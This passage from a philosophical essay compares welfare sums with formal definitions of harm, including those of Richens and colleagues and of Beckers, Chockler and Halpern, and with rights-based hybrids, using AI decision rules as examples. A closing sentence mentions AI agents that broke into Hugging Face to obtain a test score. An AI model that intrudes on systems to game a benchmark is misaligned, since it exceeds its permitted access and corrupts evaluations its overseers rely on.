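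Edwards also describes a normative baseline, the position you are morally entitled to be in. The patient is entitled to be free of both malicious doctors, so whichever one acts harms him. This is the right answer, but reaching it requires already knowing what people are entitled to. A theory of harm would then depend on a theory of rights and could not replace one.

A different difficulty, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem, arises because policies can change who is born. Almost any large policy does this by affecting who meets whom and when they have children. Suppose a country buries toxic waste cheaply, and a century later leaks shorten the lives of 1,000 people, who each have a lifetime welfare of 60. With a safer method, 1,000 different people would have lived, each with a welfare of 80. None of the actual 1,000 is worse off than they would otherwise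 have been, because under the safer policy they would never have been born.

The two ways of doing the sum now give different results. If we add up each person's gains and losses, there are no losers among the 1,000. If we compare the total welfare of the two possible populations, we get 60,000 against 80,000, which counts against the cheap method. The comparison of totals therefore shows that the policy was bad, but not that it harmed the people who live with the leaks. Anyone who thinks that it did harm them has to give up either the first premise or the counterfactual account of loss.

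### Two formal definitions

Richens and colleagues wanted a definition of harm precise enough for an AI system to use. The system's designers choose a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment. If U is the person's welfare, the harm is

max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action)).

Before acting, the system calculates the expected harm by averaging the harm over everything that might happen. It calculates the expected benefit in the same way, with the two terms reversed. The change in expected welfare is the expected benefit minus the expected harm. A welfare sum keeps only that difference, so a benefit of 30 with no harm counts the same as a benefit of 40 with a harm of 10.

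In the main example from Richens and colleagues, half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. In both cases 20 per cent of patients die, so a welfare sum ranks the treatments equally. Yet Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, which never kills a patient who would have recovered without it.

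Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, set two conditions for harm. The person must end up below a default level of welfare, *d*, and the act must have caused this outcome when some alternative would have led to a better one. Their follow-up, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures the harm as

min(*d*, *u*′) − *u*,

where *u* is the person's actual welfare and *u*′ is their welfare in the better outcome. The two definitions disagree about the treatments.

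| | Patients who die | Patients harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | Patients harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. Treatment 2 kills 20 per cent of patients, but half of these would have died anyway, so they count 10 per cent as harmed. Beckers and colleagues count all 20 per cent, because the treatment caused those deaths even if the disease would have killed some of the patients later. They also compare each treatment with every alternative, and set *d* at the welfare of a cured patient. Of the 20 per cent who die after Treatment 1, four-fifths would have survived with Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients.

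Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues can answer that the default depends on the question. If medical guidelines call for Treatment 1, then Treatment 1 should be the default, and a doctor who withholds it harms the 30 per cent of patients who die for lack of it. Beckers and colleagues also object that people normally call a less effective drug less beneficial, and call it harmful only if it is worse than nothing. That seems right about drugs, but less so about a doctor who knew which treatment would save a particular patient and chose the other.

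Both definitions can handle pre-emption. Beckers and colleagues would hold fixed the fact that the second hacker never touched the server. Removing the first hacker then saves the server, so the first hacker caused the loss. Richens and colleagues get the same answer by ignoring the first hacker's effect on the second.

Richens and colleagues argue that holding facts fixed can also blame the wrong person. Suppose a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have worked, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. Beckers and colleagues object in turn that choosing which effects to ignore gives the analyst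 too much freedom to reach a preferred answer. Both criticisms seem fair. To identify harm under either definition, somebody must first judge what the person could reasonably expect, or which effects count.

These definitions record something that a welfare sum loses, but they don't solve the napper case. Both measure harm in units of welfare, so if the owner's welfare is the same either way, the harm is zero.

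### When others gain more than the bystander loses

Suppose a project benefits the people involved by 15 and harms one bystander by 12, for a sum of +3. The project also passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Here they could pay the bystander 12 and keep 3. But the test doesn't require them to pay, so the bystander may still lose 12.

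Economists usually apply the test to money, so a change can pass even if it lowers total welfare. This happens, for example, if the others gain £15, the bystander loses £12, and a pound matters twice as much to the bystander as to them. Hicks himself later turned away from welfarism, the view that outcomes should be judged only by individuals' welfare, as Suzumura (2016) describes in *Pigou’s “Old” Welfare Economics, Hicks’s Farewell to Welfarism, and Sen’s Non-Consequentialist Economics*.

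In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) argues against welfarism, the view that welfare is the only consequence that counts. He accepts for the sake of argument that consequences decide what is right. In one of his examples, a hungry person has a welfare of 4 and a well-fed person has 10. Moving some food to the hungry person changes these to 7 and 8. In another version, the food stays where it is, but the hungry person is a sadist and tortures the other, which also produces 7 and 8. A welfarist has to judge the two results equally good, and if only the total matters, both are better than the starting point.

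The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon objected specifically to adding up welfare across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he describes Jones, who is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, while waiting until the match ends would mean another hour of pain. Suppose the wait lowers Jones's welfare by 1,000 units and the interruption lowers each viewer's by 0.01. If more than 100,000 people are watching, total welfare is higher if he is left there.

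Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. In his theory, we must be able to justify a principle to each person separately, and no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's.

Beckers and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross that makes it harder to refuse to add up different people's harms. Suppose five million people with headaches each drive to buy tablets, at a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash. Few people would object, although about five drivers will probably die. We therefore seem to trade lives for the relief of headaches, even though most people think that one early death is worse than any number of moderate headaches.

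Beckers and colleagues suggest that people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero but exaggerate an unfamiliar risk of the same size, such as that from a poisonous gas. This probably explains the judgements, but it doesn't justify them. A better reply for Scanlon's side is that each driver accepts a small risk for their own benefit, whereas Jones would suffer for the benefit of others.

It can also matter who bears the losses. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each impose a harm of size 1 on 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One harms people more or less at random, and the other harms only members of a poor minority. The total harm is the same, but most people would judge the second policy much more harshly.

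Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, had made a more sweeping objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as "side constraints", which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. If rights violations were just bad outcomes to minimise, it would be acceptable to break into one company's servers to prevent five similar break-ins elsewhere, but a side constraint forbids this. Nozick's reason was that people lead separate lives. The project with a total of +3 doesn't compensate the person who loses 12, because the gains go to other people.

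### What defenders of the sum can say

One response is to give priority to people who are worse off, for example by adding up the square roots of people's welfare levels. Suppose the bystander starts at 20 and the project benefits one person who already has 100. The bystander's square root falls by 1.6 and the other person's rises by only 0.7, so the total falls and the project fails the test. If the bystander starts at 100 and the other person at 20, the fall is 0.6 and the rise is 1.4, so the project passes. This method protects people who are badly off, whether or not they are bystanders. It also can't distinguish Sen's two cases, because both end with welfare levels of 7 and 8.

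Another response is that welfare justifies general rules, which then forbid particular acts. Edwards gives the example of battery, which in English law covers most unwanted touching, harmful or not. If the law allowed harmless touching, more people would try it, and some would misjudge the situation or start a fight. Similarly, a rule that let people enter homes or read files whenever they expected to do no damage would lead to more damage, more locks and more worry.

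This is a good reason to have such laws. But as Edwards says, whether a ban prevents harm is an empirical question, and the homeowner's complaint doesn't seem to depend on the answer. The owner objects to what this napper did, not to the encouragement it might give others.

Welfarists can also broaden well-being to include privacy and control over one's home. The intruder then makes the owner worse off by definition, and every harm is again a loss. But if any wrong counts as a loss of well-being, the first premise becomes true by stipulation, and what goes into the sum depends on a view about rights. Gains to others can still outweigh the loss. If the owner loses 2 units of well-being through the loss of privacy and the intruder gains 3 from reading the files, the sum is higher if the intruder reads them. Since the owner notices nothing, no survey of people's welfare would detect the loss.

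### Three hybrids

A decision rule can keep the welfare sum but add something to protect third parties. The table compares three ways of doing so.

| | Intruder who reads files and changes nothing | Project that gives others 15 and costs a bystander 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with extra weight on harm | Allowed, since the harm is zero | Blocked if harm counts more than 1.25 times as much as benefit |
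| Sum bounded by rights | Forbidden | Forbidden if the loss infringes a right |
| Consent or compensation | Forbidden without consent, but free if compensation is enough | Allowed if the bystander agrees or receives 12 |

Giving harm extra weight is the easiest approach to build into an AI system. Richens and colleagues subtract *λ* times the harm from welfare, where *λ* sets how averse the system is to causing harm. They tested this on a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to clinical trial data. A dose somewhat lower than the one with the greatest average effect reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent. They describe the extreme harm at the higher dose as an example of Goodhart's law.

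They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, no objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes can replace this kind of penalty. For any such objective, the effects of the actions could change so that the system does needless harm, even after retraining. Beckers and colleagues instead propose adding a fixed penalty when a policy harms some identifiable group much more than average. A single bystander can count as a group, so a penalty of more than 3 would block the project. However, no weight or penalty on harm can stop an intruder who doesn't cause any harm.

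A sum bounded by rights picks the highest total among the options that infringe nobody's rights. It rules out reading the files, however much the intruder would gain. Whether it rules out the project depends on how the bystander loses 12. Polluting the bystander's well infringes a right, but opening a better shop next door doesn't, even if the bystander loses just as much.

Strict rights forbid too much, however. *Trivial Rights Infringements* (2016) discusses an objection from the philosopher David Sobel. A driver who pulls out of a driveway sends a few particles of exhaust into a neighbour's lungs. If this infringes the neighbour's right over her own body, she could forbid the driver to use the car. One solution is to let large enough gains override a right, and another is to ignore tiny infringements, but either way somebody has to set the threshold.

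A right still exists when it is overridden. Vallentyne (2011), in *Enforcement Rights against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, holds that shooting an innocent bystander in the leg to save a million lives still infringes her right. On this view, the shooting could be justified and the bystander could still have a claim to help or an apology. A plain welfare sum doesn't account for such a claim once the total is positive.

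Requiring compensation turns the payment imagined in the Kaldor–Hicks test into a real one. This works well for the bystander, who receives 12 while the others keep 3. It fails with the intruder, because there is no loss to compensate. It also treats a theft as settled once the victim has the money back. Richens and colleagues describe a man whose friend replaces exactly what a thief took, which leaves him no poorer even though the thief still wronged him.

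Requiring consent deals with both the thief and the intruder, but it gives every affected person a veto. Suppose the loss of 12 falls on 300 people, at 0.04 each. The project could compensate them all and still have 3 left, but any one of them could refuse to consent without getting most of that 3. If several did, the project would fail and everyone would miss a possible gain.

The law of trespass mixes these approaches. According to Gordon, a sailor caught in a sudden storm may dock at a stranger's island to save his life, but the law often does not excuse other entries that would benefit society. Whether the sailor should pay for any damage is disputed. In *The Trouble with Trespass*, Oberdiek (2024) argues that someone who enters out of necessity should not be liable to the owner, partly because the law otherwise protects things better than it protects people.

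It seems right to require consent for deliberate intrusions, because an intruder can nearly always ask first or stay out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have stayed out by giving up a test score. A driver can't ask everyone who will breathe a little of the car's exhaust. For small, widespread losses like this, a tax or compensation is more practical, even though neither gives anyone the right to refuse.
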